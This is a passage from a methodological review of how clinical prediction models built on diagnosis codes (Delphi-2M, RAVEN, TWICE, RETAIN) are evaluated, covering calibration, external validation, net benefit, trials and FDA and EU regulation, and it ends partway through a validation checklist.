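An older study, *RETAIN* (Choi, Bahadori and colleagues, 2016), includes something close to a test against pairwise associations. It introduced a recurrent network that processes a patient's visits from latest to earliest and calculates how much weight to give each visit and its contents. In an appendix, Choi and colleagues used the network to predict which of 283 groups of diagnoses would appear at the next visit.

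One of the comparison methods was logistic regression on the number of times each code had appeared. It fits one weight for every pair of past and future codes. To score a future diagnosis, it multiplies each past code's count by the weight for that pair and adds the results. A simple neural network received the same counts but could also learn from combinations of codes.

| Method | Information it can use | Recall@5 | Recall@10 |
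|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | Counts, one code at a time | 43.2% | 55.8% |
| Simple neural network | Counts, including combinations | 50.7% | 65.0% |
| RETAIN | Visits in order | 54.3% | 67.7% |
| Standard recurrent network | Visits in order | 55.2% | 69.1% |

The recurrent network's recall@10 was 13.3 points higher than logistic regression's, so pairwise associations do not explain all of its success. But the simple neural network, which did not use the order of visits, also beat logistic regression by 9.2 points. Choi and colleagues suggest that next-visit prediction depends more on how often diseases occur than on their order. These scores include repeated diagnoses, however, so the extra accuracy may come mostly from predicting which old diagnoses will return.

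Order seemed to matter more when the researchers predicted a first diagnosis of heart failure. Logistic regression had an AUROC of 0.790, the simple neural network 0.826, and both RETAIN and the standard recurrent network 0.871. The researchers had matched patients with and without heart failure by age and sex, so those factors can't explain the difference. But the models could use records right up to the diagnosis, when doctors may already have suspected heart failure, so the result is weak evidence that the models can predict heart failure early.

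Counts also did well in a recent study by a different team from RAVEN's. *Count-Based Approaches Remain Strong* (Gao, Wolpin and colleagues, 2025) compared methods on eight tasks in the Stanford benchmark EHRSHOT, five of which were predicting first diagnoses. The count-based method counts diagnoses and drugs in 388 categories, once for the past year and once for all earlier years, and feeds the counts to a standard prediction model. In the test using each patient's earliest prediction, count-based models had the highest AUROC on five tasks and a system of language models had the highest on three. CLMBR, a transformer pretrained on sequences of medical events, did not have the highest on any task. Count-based models can learn from combinations of diseases, so the result is evidence only that they did not need the detailed order of events to perform well.

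#### Shuffled histories

Researchers can test how much the order of diagnoses helps prediction by shuffling the diagnoses in each patient's history. Usually, they train a model on ordered histories and shuffle only the test data, so the model is tested on input unlike its training data. A lower score then shows that this model uses order, but a model trained without order might do just as well. A fairer test is to also train a second model on shuffled histories and compare the two models' scores.

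In *Scalable Clinical Data Infrastructure and Comparative ML Evaluation for Hospitalisation Risk Prediction*, Aslam, Chapman and colleagues (2026) shuffled only the test data, but also compared their model with methods that ignore order. They used British general practice records of about 633,000 people aged 65 or over to predict emergency hospital admission within a year, not specific diagnoses. Their main model, a neural network, uses the order of events and the time between them.

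Shuffling made most of the network's scores worse. But even with the correct order, its AUROC on the test patients was 0.702, lower than the 0.733 for a form of logistic regression that ignored dates. The network had been slightly ahead of logistic regression in an earlier comparison on the training patients (0.712 against 0.705), so the ranking of these two methods is uncertain. A random forest, which also ignored dates, beat the network in both comparisons.

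Unexpectedly, shuffling raised the network's recall. Aslam and colleagues suggest that this is because the network gives older events less weight. British doctors often code a chronic disease fully when they first diagnose it but not at every later visit, so the network can give little weight to an important disease that the patient still has.

Exact timing also seems to add little beyond the order of events. In *Tokenization Tradeoffs in Structured EHR Foundation Models* (2026), the best ways of adding the time between events raised the average AUROC by 0.003.

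Codes within a visit have no meaningful order, so shuffling them should not change a model's predictions. *ExBEHRT* (2023) shuffled them 50 times for each of 50 patients, and on average at least 98% of a patient's yes-or-no predictions stayed the same. This result does not show whether the model uses the order of visits.

### Delphi-2M

The most detailed evidence about what a model has learned from past diagnoses concerns Delphi-2M. Shmatko, Jung and colleagues trained this generative model on 402,799 participants in UK Biobank, a health study of British volunteers (*Learning the natural history of human disease with generative transformers*, *Nature*, 2025). Each history lists only the first diagnosis of each disease and the person's age at the time, so the model can't raise its score by repeating old diagnoses.

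The researchers adapted GPT-2, an early language model. They replaced the position of each event in the sequence with the person's age, and made the model predict both the next event and when it will happen. They also prevented it from using one diagnosis to predict another with the same date. They added "no event" markers at random, about once every five years, so that the model can update its predictions during long periods of good health. The model uses sex, body mass, smoking and alcohol use as inputs but does not predict them.

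For each of 1,256 diagnoses and death, Delphi-2M outputs a rate. Suppose a man's rate for heart failure is 0.02 per year and his rates for everything else add up to 0.18, for a total of 0.20. Then:

chance that his next event is heart failure = 0.02 ÷ 0.20 = 10%

average time to his next event = 1 ÷ 0.20 = 5 years

chance of heart failure within a year = 1 − *e*^(−0.02) ≈ 2%

These formulas assume that the rates stay constant until the next event, which is reasonable only over short periods.

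#### How it compares with simpler predictions

Delphi-2M's average AUROC was about 0.76 among people of the same sex whose ages were within five years of each other, so age and sex explain little of it. Some predictions came only weeks before the diagnosis, when a related illness may already have been under treatment. When the researchers hid the ten years of records before each diagnosis, the average fell to 0.70, still well above chance.

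They also simulated the futures of more than 63,000 people from the age of 60. In the first year, Delphi-2M predicted 17% of diagnoses correctly, compared with 12% to 13% for predictions based on age and sex alone. After 20 years, it predicted less than 14% correctly, so it had lost most of its advantage.

Delphi-2M predicted cardiovascular disease and dementia about as well as established risk scores, and predicted death better than the Charlson and Elixhauser scores. It predicted diabetes less well than a single blood test, HbA1c, which measures average blood sugar over recent months. Its diabetes prediction could still be useful for someone who has not had the test, but would add little for a doctor who already has the result.

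#### How past diseases change its predictions

Shmatko and colleagues used a method called SHAP to find out how a past disease affects a prediction. It replaces diagnoses in a person's history with "no event" markers, in many combinations, and measures how the predicted rates change. In one person, a series of digestive diseases had raised the predicted rate of pancreatic cancer 19-fold just before the cancer was diagnosed.

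The effects also changed over time. A cancer diagnosis raised the predicted risk of death for years, while the effect of septicaemia, a severe blood infection, soon faded. A conventional analysis of death rates gave the same result. Delphi-2M has therefore learned how effects vary with the time since a diagnosis, which a simple table of lifts leaves out. A table with separate figures for each year after diagnosis might do as well as the model.

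Many of the effects were about equal in both directions: disease A raised the predicted rate of disease B about as much as B raised the rate of A. Lift has the same symmetry. Delphi-2M's design encourages this symmetry by using the same list of numbers, called an embedding, to represent a disease as both an input and a prediction. In the simplest model of this kind, the effect of A on B is the product of their embeddings, which is the same in either order. Delphi-2M's other layers can learn effects that differ by direction, but the symmetry suggests that for many pairs the model has mainly learned that the diseases occur close together in time. Shmatko and colleagues warn against treating any of these effects as causal.

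#### What it learned from the source of each record

UK Biobank combines participants' own reports with records from general practices, hospitals, and cancer and death registries. Not every source is available for every participant, and Delphi-2M learned to use these gaps when predicting diagnoses. For diseases that appear only in hospital records, its predicted rates were on average ten times higher in people who already had other hospital records. For septicaemia, which doctors diagnose in hospital in 93% of cases, the predicted rate was eight times higher in people with other hospital records.

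Part of this difference is real, because people who have been in hospital tend to be sicker. But missing records can create the same pattern among unrelated diseases. Suppose hospital records are available for only 5,000 of 10,000 people, and two independent diseases are recorded only in hospital. If each disease affects 10% of the 5,000, each appears in 500 histories and both appear together in 50. That is twice the 25 expected by chance among all 10,000 people, a lift of 2 caused by the missing records.

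Participants had to be alive to join the study, usually between the ages of 40 and 70, so the data contain no deaths before they joined. They also reported their smoking and drinking when they joined. A model could therefore have learned that the risk of death rises as soon as lifestyle information appears in a person's record. To prevent this, the researchers randomly moved the dates of that information by between 20 years earlier and 40 years later, although they think this probably also made the real effects of lifestyle appear weaker.

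### What explanations and plausibility ratings can prove

Researchers often support their claims by showing that a model's internal workings make medical sense. In a map of Delphi-2M's embeddings, for example, diseases from the same ICD chapter are close together, although the model had no information about the chapters, and diabetes is near the eye and nerve damage it causes. Shmatko and colleagues explain that this grouping comes purely from which diseases occur together, and the sources of the records account for some of the finer clusters. Such a map is evidence that a model has learned comorbidity, including artefacts of the records, but not that it has learned anything more.

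Attention weights have a different limitation. RETAIN can divide its score for heart failure exactly among the codes in a patient's history, but only if the attention weights stay fixed. Removing a code would also change the weights, so a code's share of the score is not the same as how much the score would change without it.

Choi and colleagues reversed the order of one patient's visits, which lowered her predicted risk of heart failure from 24.7% to 9.0%. This shows that RETAIN uses order, but not that order makes it more accurate. Adding two heart drugs to her record lowered the predicted risk from 24.7% to 21.7%. The researchers took this as a sign that proper medication can reduce the risk of heart failure, but it is weak evidence because patients who receive a drug differ from those who do not, and the model cannot determine what would have happened without the drug.

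A better approach is to compare a model's internals with what its input codes would produce by themselves. *TRAIL-UKB* (Antal, Csutora and colleagues, 2026) does this for a small transformer inspired by Delphi-2M and trained on the same kind of data. It uses a second network, a sparse autoencoder, to break the model's internal numbers into thousands of "features", only a few of which are active at a time.

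Suppose 60% of a feature's activity is on diagnoses of acid reflux and 40% is on stomach ulcers. If 20% of people with reflux and 30% of people with ulcers also have gastritis, the expected share with gastritis is:

0.6 × 20% + 0.4 × 30% = 24%

If the actual share is also 24%, the feature's apparent link with gastritis comes entirely from the reflux and ulcer codes. If it is 40%, the feature also reflects something beyond those codes. Antal and colleagues found some features linked to combinations of diseases and others linked to how the data were collected, and they point out that accurate predictions don't show which kind a model relies on. The features aren't fully stable. When the team repeated the analysis three times on the same model, 53% of the well-supported features appeared in at least two runs. The model also uses both earlier and later diagnoses to fill in missing ones, so it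 may work differently from a forecasting model.

Wei, Dan and Wu (2026), in *Marrying Generative Model of Healthcare Events with Digital Twin of Social Determinants*, argue that models like Delphi mostly learn patterns of healthcare use, not the causes of disease. They used a language model to measure how similar the descriptions of two diseases are, then tested how well Delphi predicts one disease after the other. Similarity made little difference across all 7,536 pairs, but when the diseases came from different ICD chapters, Delphi predicted better for pairs with similar descriptions. The result doesn't establish their claim, because diseases with similar descriptions often have related causes, and a model that had learned those causes should also predict these pairs better.

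Researchers can also ask clinicians whether a model's predictions look plausible. This can catch obvious errors, such as a pregnancy code for a man, but it doesn't show that a prediction fits the particular patient, because the real future of another patient of the same age and sex would usually look plausible too. *Medical world models in healthcare* (Fan, Cong and colleagues, 2026), a review of models that simulate patients' health, warns that better generative models make it easier to produce futures that look plausible but are clinically wrong. Clinicians' ratings can also penalise the most valuable predictions, since a correct warning that no doctor would have expected may look like a mistake.

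Ratings would be more informative if clinicians compared several possible futures for the same patient without knowing where each came from. One could come from the model, one from a table of pairwise associations, and one from a real patient with a similar age, sex and comorbidity score. If clinicians did not prefer the model's prediction, its plausibility would be no evidence that the model had learned more than the simpler methods. Even if they did prefer it, researchers would still have to check which future was closest to what happened to the patient.

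### Are common associations enough?

A model can be useful without discovering new associations, because the common ones are real medical knowledge. Doctors watch for heart failure after a heart attack because the link is well known. A model could apply thousands of such links to every patient, including those whose doctor is busy or has never met them. Delphi-2M does this for more than 1,000 diseases at once, most of which probably have no dedicated risk score.

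This is a good argument for using predictions based on common associations, but a weaker one for using a complex model to make them. If a doctor has overlooked a patient's risk of heart failure, a reminder could change the patient's care even if it contains no information beyond the patient's age, sex and known diseases. But logistic regression could produce much the same reminder, and doctors could check which diagnoses led to it. Aslam and colleagues recommend logistic regression for general practice patients partly for this reason. A more complex model has to predict well enough to justify being harder to check.

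The argument also applies only to associations that are medically real. Doctors can use the link between heart attack and heart failure anywhere, but the link between septicaemia and having other hospital records depends partly on how UK Biobank collected its data. Doctors at a hospital with complete records for all its patients would have no reason to expect the same pattern.

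## What must be shown before the predictions are trusted

How much evidence a prediction needs depends on what people will do with it. A wrong diagnosis in an artificial patient record may waste some of a researcher's time. The same error about a real patient could send a healthy person for a heart scan or leave a sick person without one.

| Use | Example | What has to be right |
|---|---|---|
| Research simulation | Artificial records for trying out a study design | How often diagnoses occur, alone and together, without copying real patients |
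| Population planning | Estimating how many heart failure clinics a region will need | Total cases by age, sex and area |
| Prompt to a clinician | Suggesting a heart scan for the invented 67-year-old woman | Her own risk, and the effect of the prompt on her care |
| Automatic action | Booking the scan without asking anyone | The same, plus a limit on the harm from mistakes that no doctor catches |

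Shmatko and colleagues tested whether Delphi-2M's simulated histories could be used for research by training a second version of the model only on them. They reported that this version had an average AUROC of 0.74 on real people, three percentage points below the original. The simulated histories were no more similar to the training records than other real people's histories were, so there was no sign that the model was copying patients. Research use doesn't require any particular simulated future to come true.

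Health planners need accurate totals, and errors about individuals matter less to them because many cancel out. When Shmatko and colleagues used Delphi-2M to simulate people's futures from the age of 60, the disease rates at ages 70 to 75 closely matched the real ones. But UK Biobank's volunteers are wealthier, better educated and more often white than the British population, and few of their records extend beyond 80. Shmatko and colleagues warn that the model is unreliable beyond that age, when people tend to need the most care. Planners would have to compare the predicted totals with recent records from the region they are planning for.

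A prompt or an automatic action affects one patient at a time, so errors don't cancel out across patients. Choosing treatments automatically is even further off, because TWICE's forecasts moved in the same direction for opposite treatments.

### Testing on later years and at other hospitals

Most test scores, including RAVEN's and TWICE's main results, come from a random split, in which the test patients attended the same hospitals in the same years as the training patients. Hama and colleagues distinguish two harder tests. Temporal validation uses later records from the same setting, and geographic validation uses records from another place. External validation tests a finished model on patients from an institution or population it was not trained on.

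Delphi-2M has had both kinds of test. Shmatko and colleagues trained it on records up to the end of June 2020, then tested it on 471,057 participants' records from the next two years. Its average AUROC was 0.69. Most of these participants' earlier records had been in the training data, so the test covered a new period but mostly the same people.

The team then applied the unchanged model to 1.93 million Danes, aged 50 to 80 at the start of 2016, and it achieved an average AUROC of 0.67. It mostly predicted the same diseases well in Denmark as in Britain, with a correlation of 0.76.

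The small drop is impressive because the Danish data contained less information. They came from hospital and death registers and had nothing on weight, smoking or alcohol. Patterns caused only by gaps in UK Biobank's records should not help in Denmark, so much of what Delphi-2M learned must reflect either disease itself or diagnostic habits the two countries share. A Danish planner would also need to know whether the predicted rates match Danish rates, which AUROC doesn't measure.

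#### What is lost when codes are mapped

Using a model on records from another hospital or period often requires converting diagnoses between coding systems. The Danish records used ICD-8 until the mid-1990s, and the researchers converted those diagnoses with a published table. They also removed any codes that did not occur in UK Biobank.

Converting ICD-9 codes to ICD-10 can introduce errors even when every code has an equivalent. American ICD-9 rules allowed the code for an acute heart attack (410) for eight weeks after the event, while ICD-10 allows its equivalent (I21) for only four. A patient who sees her doctor six weeks after a heart attack can therefore receive the acute code under ICD-9 but not under ICD-10. If researchers simply replace 410 with I21, the model will learn to predict I21 at follow-up visits more often than it appears in real ICD-10 records.

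To test a model across the American switch from ICD-9 to ICD-10, researchers can train it on visits before October 2015 and test it on later ones. They should also count new diagnoses month by month. A sudden jump in October 2015 would suggest that converting the codes made existing conditions look like new diagnoses. RAVEN's records begin in January 2013 but its vocabulary uses ICD-10, so someone presumably converted the codes from the first 33 months. Because its training and test patients both span the switch, its scores don't show how well it would work with a new coding system.

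Gao and colleagues' test of RAVEN on Stanford's EHRSHOT benchmark shows how much can be lost when diagnoses are converted from one coding system to another. EHRSHOT records diagnoses in SNOMED, a detailed clinical vocabulary, so the team had to convert them to ICD-10.

| Type of record | Distinct codes that RAVEN could use | Recorded events that RAVEN could use |
|---|---|---|
| Diagnoses | 6,211 of 11,598 (54%) | 29% |
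| Drugs | 3,743 of 5,433 (69%) | 92% |

More than half of the diagnosis codes had a usable equivalent, but they accounted for only 29% of the diagnoses in the records, so the codes without one were on average more common. The drug codes without an equivalent were mostly rare. Counting codes alone would be misleading in both cases, so researchers should also report the share of events covered. RAVEN's vocabulary also has no hierarchy, so a code without a match can't count towards a broader category.

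RAVEN could use about 25% of the rows in the Stanford data. Most of the rest were vital signs, which it had not been trained to use.

#### RAVEN at Stanford

With this reduced input and no training on Stanford patients, RAVEN predicted first diagnoses of six diseases in the year after a hospital stay. The best of four models trained on all the Stanford training data scored higher on every disease. The gap was small for high blood pressure (0.718 against RAVEN's 0.705) and large for pancreatic cancer (0.885 against 0.786). These comparisons use whichever of RAVEN's three versions did best on each disease, which slightly overstates its performance.

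RAVEN compared better with the local models when they had little training data. For high blood pressure and lupus, none of the four local models matched RAVEN's best version when they were trained on up to 128 patients with the disease and 128 without. A hospital with few past cases might therefore do better with an imported model than with its own. The test can't show how much of RAVEN's disadvantage came from the missing data, because the local models could use all the rows. Training a local model on the same 25% would help answer this.

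Scores from two hospitals are also hard to compare when the evaluations differ. RAVEN's AUROC for pancreatic cancer was higher at Stanford, with a quarter of the data, than at its own hospital (0.786 against 0.693). This is probably because EHRSHOT, the Stanford dataset, includes diagnoses made in the first year after the prediction, which Gao and colleagues' evaluation left out. Some of the Stanford patients may already have been having tests for cancer when the prediction was made.

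#### TWICE at outside hospitals

Lyu and colleagues tested TWICE on two public intensive care databases without retraining it. The results cover 17 tasks, such as predicting low blood pressure, ventilation or death, but not diagnosis codes, which the researchers did not convert. They compared TWICE with the best of the 144 models they had trained specifically for such tasks.

| Test data | TWICE, average AUROC | Comparison model, average AUROC |
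|---|---|---|
| Mass General Brigham (training hospitals) | 0.830 | 0.829 |
| MIMIC-IV (one Boston hospital) | 0.737 | 0.741 |
| eICU (133 American hospitals) | 0.763 | 0.734 |

Guessing scores 0.5, so TWICE's advantage over guessing fell by 28% in MIMIC-IV and 20% in eICU. The comparison model's advantage fell by at least as much in eICU and nearly as much in MIMIC-IV. Lyu and colleagues conclude that most of the fall came from differences between the databases, which seems right. But a hospital that bought either model would get the lower performance whatever the cause. The fall might be larger at other hospitals, because the team used only eICU hospitals that recorded heart rates and drug orders reasonably well.

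#### The Epic sepsis model

A case from 2021 shows why hospitals should do such tests before they switch a model on. Hundreds of American hospitals were using a model from the record-system supplier Epic to warn of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Epic had reported AUROCs of 0.76 to 0.83. In *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model in Hospitalized Patients*, Wong, Otles and colleagues (2021) tested the model on 38,455 hospital stays in Michigan and found an AUROC of 0.63.

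At the alarm threshold studied, the model flagged 18% of all stays but missed 67% of the stays with sepsis. Only 12% of the flagged stays involved sepsis. An alarm could have helped most when doctors had not given antibiotics in time, but the model flagged such patients in only 7% of all sepsis cases. This was an older model for a single acute condition, so its results don't show how well RAVEN or Delphi-2M would perform. But it had reached hundreds of hospitals before an independent team published these results.

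### Are the probabilities right?

Calibration is the agreement between predicted probabilities and observed frequencies. If a model predicts a 35% risk of heart failure for each of 100 patients, about 35 of them should develop it. The invented example below groups 1,000 patients by their predicted risk.

| Predicted risk | Patients | Predicted cases | Actual cases | Actual risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
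| 5% | 600 | 30 | 18 | 3% |
| 15% | 300 | 45 | 24 | 8% |
| 35% | 100 | 35 | 18 | 18% |
| All patients | 1,000 | 110 | 60 | 6% |

The model puts the groups in the right order but predicts almost twice as many cases as there are. The expected calibration error averages the gap between predicted and actual risk, weighting each group by its size:

0.6 × 0.02 + 0.3 × 0.07 + 0.1 × 0.17 = 0.05

The typical prediction is therefore wrong by 5 percentage points. The invented woman has a predicted risk of 35%, and her doctor orders a scan for anyone above 20%. If the actual risk among patients like her is 18%, she gets a scan she would not have gotten with an accurate prediction. AUROC can't detect this problem, because halving every predicted risk would not change it.

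#### RAVEN's probabilities before and after correction

RAVEN's uncorrected scores are poor estimates of probability. Across its seven diseases, the average calibration error at two years was 1.3 percentage points (0.0132), which is large given that the diseases followed only 1.1% of prediction windows on average. For all seven, the scores were less accurate than giving everyone the disease's average rate.

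The way RAVEN combines codes is probably part of the reason. It converts the probability of each code that defines a disease into log-odds, ln(*p* ÷ (1 − *p*)), adds these up and converts the total back into a probability. A probability of 1% has log-odds of −4.6. If a disease has ten codes, each with a probability of 1%, the total is −46, which converts to about one chance in 10²⁰. This is far too low, because the real chance of at least one of the codes is between 1% and 10%. Patients with higher probabilities for the same codes still get higher totals, so the ranking can be good even when the combined probability is wrong.

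The results for dementia fit this explanation. Dementia followed 0.75% of windows, and the calibration error was also 0.75 percentage points, as would happen if nearly all predicted risks were close to zero. For some other diseases, the scores were too high.

Gao and colleagues corrected the scores with a standard method called Platt scaling. It fits two numbers, *a* and *b*, on the validation patients:

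corrected risk = 1 ÷ (1 + *e*^−(*a* + *b* × score))

A higher score still gives a higher risk, so AUROC doesn't change. On the test patients, the average calibration error fell from 0.0132 to 0.00085 at two years, and from 0.0452 to 0.00318 at five years. Errors could still be large among the few patients at high risk, even when the average over everyone is small. For heart failure, the remaining error was 0.00073. Even if all of it fell on the 5% of windows with the highest risk, their risks would be off by only about 1.5 percentage points on average.

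The correction used patients from the same health system and years as the test. Another hospital would have to repeat the correction with its own patients, because its disease rates and coding habits will differ.

#### Risks that fall over time

The chance of getting a disease within three years can't be lower than the chance of getting it within two. RAVEN's scores often break this rule. When the team computed risks at one, two, three, four and five years, the score fell at least once in 53% of windows for heart failure and 80% for prostate cancer.

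This probably happens because RAVEN predicts which codes will appear at a visit on a given future date, not whether a disease will appear by then. A code can be less likely at a visit in year five than at one in year two. Correcting the scores separately for each period would not guarantee consistent risks. Gao and colleagues therefore recommend using the uncorrected scores only to rank patients and suggest adding a component designed to estimate risk over time.

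Counting risks from the same complete simulated futures avoids this problem, but the risks can still be badly calibrated. TWICE had an average calibration error of 0.030 on its 19 intensive care tasks, compared with 0.012 for the best model trained on those tasks. Delphi-2M's predicted rates closely matched the number of cases in each five-year age group, but this test used UK Biobank participants.

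### How many false alarms is a true one worth?

To turn risks into alarms, a hospital has to choose a threshold. A low threshold finds more cases and raises more false alarms. Net benefit puts both on one scale, using the lowest risk at which a doctor would want to act, *t*. A doctor who would order a heart scan at a risk of 5% accepts 19 unnecessary scans for each case found, so each false alarm cancels 1/19 of the value of a true one:

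net benefit = true alarms − false alarms × *t* ÷ (1 − *t*)

Gao and colleagues don't report net benefit, but their alarm figures for heart failure within two years are enough to calculate it. The table gives the results per 100,000 prediction windows, of which about 1,100 were followed by heart failure.

| Windows flagged | True alarms | False alarms | Net benefit if *t* = 2% | If *t* = 5% | If *t* = 10% |
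|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Top 1% | 136 | 864 | 118 | 91 | 40 |
| Top 5% | 409 | 4,591 | 315 | 167 | −101 |
| Enough to find half the cases (about 8%) | 550 | 7,720 | 392 | 144 | −308 |
| All | 1,100 | 98,900 | −918 | −4,105 | −9,889 |

The right threshold depends on the follow-up. If it is a cheap blood test, a doctor might act at a risk of 2%, and the widest of the three selective policies is best. If it is an invasive procedure worth doing only at a risk of 10% or more, flagging the top 5% does more harm than good, but flagging the top 1% is still worthwhile. Going from 1% to 5% adds 273 true alarms and 3,727 false ones, so it is worthwhile only if finding one more case justifies about 14 or more false alarms.

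RAVEN is worth using only if its net benefit is positive and higher than that of simpler models at the threshold doctors would use. The calculation is also based on the assumption that finding a case early helps the patient, which only a trial can show.

The figures would also change in real use, because a hospital can't know in advance which patients will receive the diagnosis within a year and so can't exclude them. Including them would make more of the alarms correct, although some alarms would come too late to be useful. One patient can also contribute several windows, so 5,000 flagged windows may come from fewer than 5,000 people.

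### Checking the alarms against patients' notes

In these figures, an alarm counts as true if it is followed by a code or drug that defines the disease. Chart review can show whether the patient actually developed the disease after the prediction. Without knowing what the model predicted, clinicians read the notes, scans and test results of a random sample of patients. They decide whether each patient had the disease and, if so, when it probably began.

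Suppose they review 200 of the 4,591 false alarms in the top 5% and find that ten of the patients (5%) did have heart failure that nobody had coded. At that rate, about 230 of all the false alarms would be correct, raising the share of true alarms from 8% to 13%. Suppose they also review 100 of the original 409 true alarms and find that 30 of the patients already had clear signs of heart failure on the date of the prediction. At that rate, only about 286 of the 409 would be genuine forecasts.

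The sample should include patients without an alarm, or reviewers can't estimate how many cases the model missed. Small samples also leave a lot of uncertainty. For example, ten cases in 200 is consistent with a true rate of about 3% to 9%.

### Checking groups of patients separately

A model can perform well on average but poorly for the people who most need its predictions. RAVEN's AUROC for a first heart attack within five years was 0.754 overall. Among men aged 70 to 80, it was 0.525, hardly better than guessing, while a simple model based on demographics and healthcare use scored 0.597. Heart attacks followed 12% of these men's windows, compared with 3% overall. The researchers tested 88 groups, so a few bad results could be due to chance, and the two models' uncertainty ranges for this group overlap. Still, a hospital would want to repeat this test before using the model for older men.

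Delphi-2M predicts more disease for people in deprived areas and less for white participants, which matches UK Biobank's records. This calibration is a good result only if the records are equally complete for every group, which also needs to be checked. If one group has less access to doctors, more of its disease goes unrecorded, and a model perfectly calibrated to the codes will underestimate that group's risk.

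Missing information can make such checks impossible. Gao and colleagues' table of patient characteristics gives an ethnicity (Hispanic or non-Hispanic) for only about 17% of RAVEN's patients, so a comparison by ethnicity would leave out most of the people the model learned from.

### Silent running and trials

In a silent trial, the model runs on live records, but no clinician sees its predictions. Researchers save each prediction and later compare it with what happened. This is the best test for label leakage, because the model can use only what is in the system when it makes each prediction. It also reveals practical problems, such as a laboratory feed that arrives a day late or a software update that changes the codes.

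A health system can find out within a week whether its staff can handle a model's alarms. If it flags 5% of 100,000 patients a year, there will be about 20 alarms per working day. Checking a two-year forecast, however, takes at least two years, and by then the hospital may have changed its coding or the developer may have released a new model.

A silent trial can show that predictions are accurate but not that they help anyone. To test whether they help, researchers need a prospective trial that randomly assigns patients or clinics to receive the predictions or not. If whole clinics are randomised, doctors don't have to ignore, when treating one patient, what they learned from the predictions for another.

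The outcome should be something that matters to patients, such as emergency admissions for heart failure. Diagnosis codes are a poor choice because doctors who order more scans will also record more heart failure. A control group is also essential because an alarm can lead to treatment that prevents the disease. The alarm then looks false in the records, so a model that works well can appear to get worse.

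Such a trial would have to be large. Suppose 8% of flagged patients would normally have an emergency admission within two years, and acting on the flags prevents a quarter of those admissions. Researchers would need about 2,550 flagged patients in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting that effect. If the model flags 5% of patients, they would have to screen about 100,000 people.

No trial of this kind appears to have been published for a model that predicts diagnosis codes across many diseases. The published tests of RAVEN, Delphi-2M and TWICE all use past records. Fan and colleagues searched the literature in July 2026 for models that simulate how patients' health changes, and found 14 studies that met their strict definition. They describe most of the current research as retrospective, limited to particular tasks, or preclinical. They did not search specifically for trials of diagnosis-code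 models, so they could have missed one.

### Reporting standards

Two international standards help readers judge a prediction study. One is the *TRIPOD+AI statement*, in which Collins, Moons and colleagues (2024) list 27 items that a paper should report, whether its model is a regression or a neural network. The list replaces the 2015 version, which they say researchers should no longer use. They define evaluation as measuring how well a model ranks patients, how well calibrated it is and how clinically useful it is, so a paper that gives only recall@k or AUROC reports only part of an evaluation. They write that "there is no such thing as a validated prediction model", because a test shows only how a model performed in one setting.

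TRIPOD+AI covers only reporting, so a paper can follow it fully and still describe a bad model. Reviewers use PROBAST+AI to judge whether the study itself was sound. It has 16 questions about how researchers developed the model and 18 about how they evaluated it, according to *Traditional statistics and artificial intelligence-based prognostic models for predicting type 2 diabetes*, a review that used it. The questions cover the participants, the predictors, the outcome and the analysis. A single answer of "no" or "probably no" puts the area it covers at high risk of bias, as *Prediction models for mortality in patients with sepsis* explains. Six further items cover whether the study fits the reader's own patients and purpose.

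Neither standard is legally binding. Collins and colleagues also list guidelines for later stages: DECIDE-AI for the first small studies in real care, SPIRIT-AI for trial protocols, and CONSORT-AI for trial results.

### What American and European law requires

In the United States, the main question is whether the software counts as a medical device. If it does, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) can require clearance or approval before sale. The FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), guidance reissued on January 29, explains the four conditions that software must all meet to be exempt under a federal law. The right-hand column applies them to a model that shows a doctor a patient's risks.

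| Condition for exemption | A model based on diagnosis codes |
|---|---|
| Does not analyse medical images, or signals from tests or sensors | Should pass if codes are its only input |
| Displays or analyses medical information | Should pass |
| Supports or makes recommendations to a health professional | Passes if a professional receives the prediction, but not if a patient does |
| Lets the professional review the basis for the recommendation, so that they don't mainly rely on the software | Difficult for a large neural network, and impossible if the software acts automatically |

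Whether software is regulated as a device also depends on how soon the predicted event is expected. Software that predicts future cardiovascular risk from established clinical data can be exempt, but software that predicts an imminent event is a device, according to the law firm AGG's *(Don’t Fear) the Regulator*. A five-year forecast of heart failure therefore has a better chance of exemption than an alarm in intensive care. Adding unvalidated inputs to the cardiovascular risk software would also make it a device.

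The guidance is not binding and leaves a lot unclear. Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026), another law firm's analysis, covers the January 6 version, which the current one replaced. The firm notes that the FDA wants recommendations to rest on "well-understood and accepted sources", such as clinical guidelines, but does not explain how this applies to AI or proprietary algorithms. Exemption is also not evidence that a model is accurate. The FDA doesn't review an exempt model as a device before sale, so the hospital has to check the evidence itself.

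The European Union regulates medical software under its medical device rules and is adding further duties through the AI Act. For high-risk systems, these include risk management, data quality checks, technical documentation, human oversight and appropriate accuracy. Amendments that came into force in July 2026 delayed these duties (Orrick, *EU AI Act Update*, 2026). The duties will apply from December 2, 2027 to high-risk uses that the Act lists, and from August 2, 2028 to AI in products that already have their own safety laws, such as medical devices.

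Medical device makers did not get the exemption from most of the overlapping duties that machinery makers won. They will probably have to follow both sets of rules, according to Mondaq's *EU AI Act Omnibus Provisional Deal Announced*, which describes the deal before the final text came out. The European Commission can still reduce the overlap where both sets of rules have the same requirements. The amendments also make it easier to use sensitive data, such as ethnicity, to check for bias when strictly necessary, but they don't require anyone to check.

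These rules mostly don't apply to research simulations and regional planning, because neither guides any individual's care. Shmatko and colleagues make the same point about using Delphi-2M for planning.

### A checklist, in order

The steps below start with those that take the least work, and failing an early step can make the later ones pointless. Research simulation mainly needs steps 1, 3 and 4. Planning needs most of steps 1 to 8, and a prompt to a clinician needs all 12. An automatic action also needs all 12, with a trial of the automatic system itself, then constant monitoring and a quick way to switch the system off.

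| Step | Test | What failure would mean |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Every input was available at the time of the prediction | The scores are invalid, and researchers must rebuild the dataset |
| 2 | The model beats simple rules and simple models on new diagnoses | It may help with record-keeping, but there is no case for using it to warn of new disease |
| 3 | It works for rare codes as well as common ones | Users should restrict it to the diseases it can predict |
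| 4 | Its simulated diagnoses occur together as often as real ones | Its simulations are unsuitable for studying comorbidity, though its risks for single diseases may still be sound |
| 5 | It works on later years and across changes of coding system | It has learned habits of a particular period, or the code conversion is faulty |
| 6 | It works at other hospitals | Only the original hospital has grounds to use it |
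| 7 | Its probabilities match local frequencies | It can rank patients, but nobody should quote its risks until someone corrects them |
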